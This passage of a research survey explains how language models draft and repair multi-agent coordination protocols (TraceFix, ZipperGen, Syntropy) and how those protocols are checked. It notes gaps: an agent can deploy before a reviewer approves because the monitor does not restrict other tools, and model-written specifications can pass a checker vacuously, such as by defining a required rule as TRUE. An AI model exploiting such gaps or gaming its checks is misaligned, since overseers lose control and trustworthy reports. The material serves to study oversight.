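Neither variant can cause a deadlock, because Executor always gets a message that it accepts. But the definition of refinement provides no way to require that Reviewer keep the option to refuse or that it read the plan first. A designer who lets a model refine Reviewer has to check these two requirements separately.

### Repairing drafts with counterexamples

In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the whole protocol from a plain description of the task. Claude Opus 4.6 first lists the agents, the resources they share, the channels between them, and the messages allowed on each channel. It then writes one process per agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code. A tool translates the processes into TLA+, a language that describes systems as states and steps.

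A model checker called TLC then explores every order in which the agents could act, normally with at most three messages waiting in each channel. It checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, locks an agent still holds when it finishes, and messages left unread at the end. If it finds a fault, Claude receives the run that led to it and edits the processes. TraceFix thus automates the third view, since it checks the agents' processes together without a global protocol to compare them with.

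The 48 test tasks range from software builds to drug discovery, with three to seven agents each. TLC passed 30 of the first drafts, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed on the first draft, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did. The nine tasks that involved only locks and no messages all passed on the first draft. On average, writing and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33.

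Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In one task, four researchers write a survey paper with the help of a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. In the first draft of the protocol, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. If the reviewer asked a researcher for a revision, the researcher sent the analyst a second request and waited forever, which also blocked the reviewer and the editor. TLC needed 97 steps to show this. In the repaired protocol, the analyst continues until every researcher has finished.

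Testing can easily miss such faults. In a software task, TLC found that a developer and a build agent could each hold a lock that the other needed. When Xia and colleagues ran agents with this protocol nine times, none of the runs deadlocked, though the agents completed less of the task when tools failed.

Another five repairs were needed because TLC ran out of time. To let the check finish, Claude simplified how agents retry failed steps, or the limit on waiting messages was lowered. The simulated tools still produced the full range of retries at run time, so the check no longer covered everything the agents might do. One manufacturing task timed out again when the researchers re-ran it with the standard limit, so its earlier success presumably depended on one of these changes.

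### From verified processes to prompts

TraceFix copies each verified process word for word into the prompt of the agent that should follow it. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list of channels and resources does not allow.

TLC's result depends on the order of steps, but the monitor does not enforce that order. An agent can send a permitted message too early or request locks in the wrong order, and either mistake can bring back a deadlock that the repairs had removed. The monitor also does not restrict the agents' other tools. In the approval protocol, Executor's prompt would include the instruction to wait for approval, but nothing would stop Executor from calling the deployment tool first.

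The researchers then compared four methods of running all 48 tasks, using GPT-5 mini as the agents' model and 432 runs per method. A livelock is a run in which agents stay busy without making progress.

| Set-up | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| Verified protocol in the prompts | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Protocol in the prompts, plus the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
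| Mediator that handles all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |

This comes closer than the dining philosophers to the missing comparison of free conversation, instructions and enforcement. Adding the monitor to the prompts cut deadlocks and livelocks by more than half. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to agents that took steps in the wrong order, and suggest tracking each agent's position in its process. The monitor would then work like the state tables in the fifth view.

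The experiment does not isolate the effect of the protocol in the prompts, because the agents in the chat room also lacked locks and channels. It reports deadlocks and livelocks as one figure and does not test enforcement of projected local protocols.

The mediator, which enforces protocols strictly, had the lowest rate of deadlocks and livelocks. But when a tool failed unexpectedly, its agents could not adapt and often left the last objectives unfinished. A planner that writes protocols for strict enforcement therefore has to include branches for such failures.

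A smaller experiment tested the benefit of verification itself. On 15 tasks, agents under the same monitor followed either a protocol that had passed TLC or one that had failed. Deadlocks and livelocks occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed protocols and 14.1% of runs with those that passed, so repairing the protocol helped but did not eliminate them.

### What remains when the model makes a mistake

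The three methods protect against different mistakes:

| Method | What the model writes | What happens to a faulty draft | What holds for an accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipperGen | The whole global workflow | ZipperGen returns it with an error message, but adds missing control messages itself | The agents cannot deadlock, and they carry out the workflow as written |
| Syntropy | A new local protocol for one role | Syntropy discards it | The new version can safely replace the old one |
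| TraceFix | A process for every agent | The model repairs it with the help of a failing run | The processes cannot deadlock within the limits of the check |

ZipperGen's guarantee carries over best to the running system because software executes the projected programs. TraceFix relies on the model behind each agent to follow its process without enforcement.

None of the three methods checks whether the protocol does what its author wanted, so each could accept one that doesn't. In TraceFix, for instance, a draft in which every agent stops immediately would pass all four checks. Only the arithmetic test measured how often protocols differ from what their author wanted, and a single instruction caused every error in that test.

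Research on TLA+ suggests that when a specification written by a language model passes a model checker, the checker has often tested no real behaviour. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write 300 specifications from English descriptions. Only 30 passed the model checker with the properties it was given. Of those, nine never left their starting state, and another nine were checked only for whether their variables had the right types. The checker tested real behaviour in the remaining 12.

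A later study, *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), compared model-written specifications with versions written by people. A specification counted as correct only if it allowed the same behaviour as the human-written version, a criterion similar to protocol fidelity. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid TLA+ in 80.4% of its attempts but matched the behaviour in only 38.4%. For GPT-5 the figures were 66.1% and 10.9%. The test rejects some correct specifications that use different variables, so the true match rates are probably somewhat higher.

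A check also gives little assurance if the model writes the rule that its protocol must satisfy. The researchers point out that a specification can pass by defining a required rule as TRUE, which always holds. The person responsible should therefore write any important safety rule and have software test every generated protocol against it. A rule such as "Executor never deploys before Reviewer approves" stays the same even when the planner changes the protocol. TLC can check such a rule along with the four that TraceFix already uses, but ZipperGen would need an additional check.

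### Who checks the protocol

Where no fixed rule applies, somebody has to compare the protocol with what the group is supposed to do. ZipperGen logs generated workflows, but unless execution is deliberately paused first, a person will see them only after they have run.

Specialists can judge fairly consistently whether a description matches a formal specification. For *TLA+-Bench*, six people with TLA+ experience checked 400 descriptions against their specifications. Two people read each description, and they agreed in 94% of cases. However, some of the six belonged to the research team, and half of the specifications in the collection have at most 23 lines of code. The result does not show that a manager responsible for a deployment rule could find a mistake in a generated workflow.

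The form of the protocol probably also affects how easily people can understand it. A ZipperGen workflow is one text that can be read from top to bottom, while a reader of TraceFix's output may have to work out how seven separate processes interact. Meaningful names also help people understand formal specifications, as Bisharat and colleagues note, so a planner should call a message "approve-deploy" rather than "m2".

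Having another model review the protocol is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models often misread a request the same way. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) gave three models ten coding tasks, each with a conflict hidden in the request. In nine tasks, all three models resolved the conflict the same way. Their programs passed the tests the models had written themselves, but every program violated the request.

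Under FCP, which Shashank proposes, people don't have to read formal text. Two models separately translate the request into formal rules, and software searches for a case in which the translations give different results. Whoever wrote the request then decides what should happen in that case. For the arithmetic task, the question might be "If x = 3, should the result be 0 or –10?" For an approval protocol, it might be "May Reviewer approve a plan before reading it?" Anyone who knows what the system is for can answer such questions.

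FCP caught 30 of the 33 violations in the coding tasks. The other three were all in one task, and FCP missed them because both translations had resolved an ambiguous phrase the same way, leaving no disagreement to ask about. Shashank tested it on programs, hardware designs, a text prompt and a single agent, so it is still unknown how well it would work for protocols with several agents.
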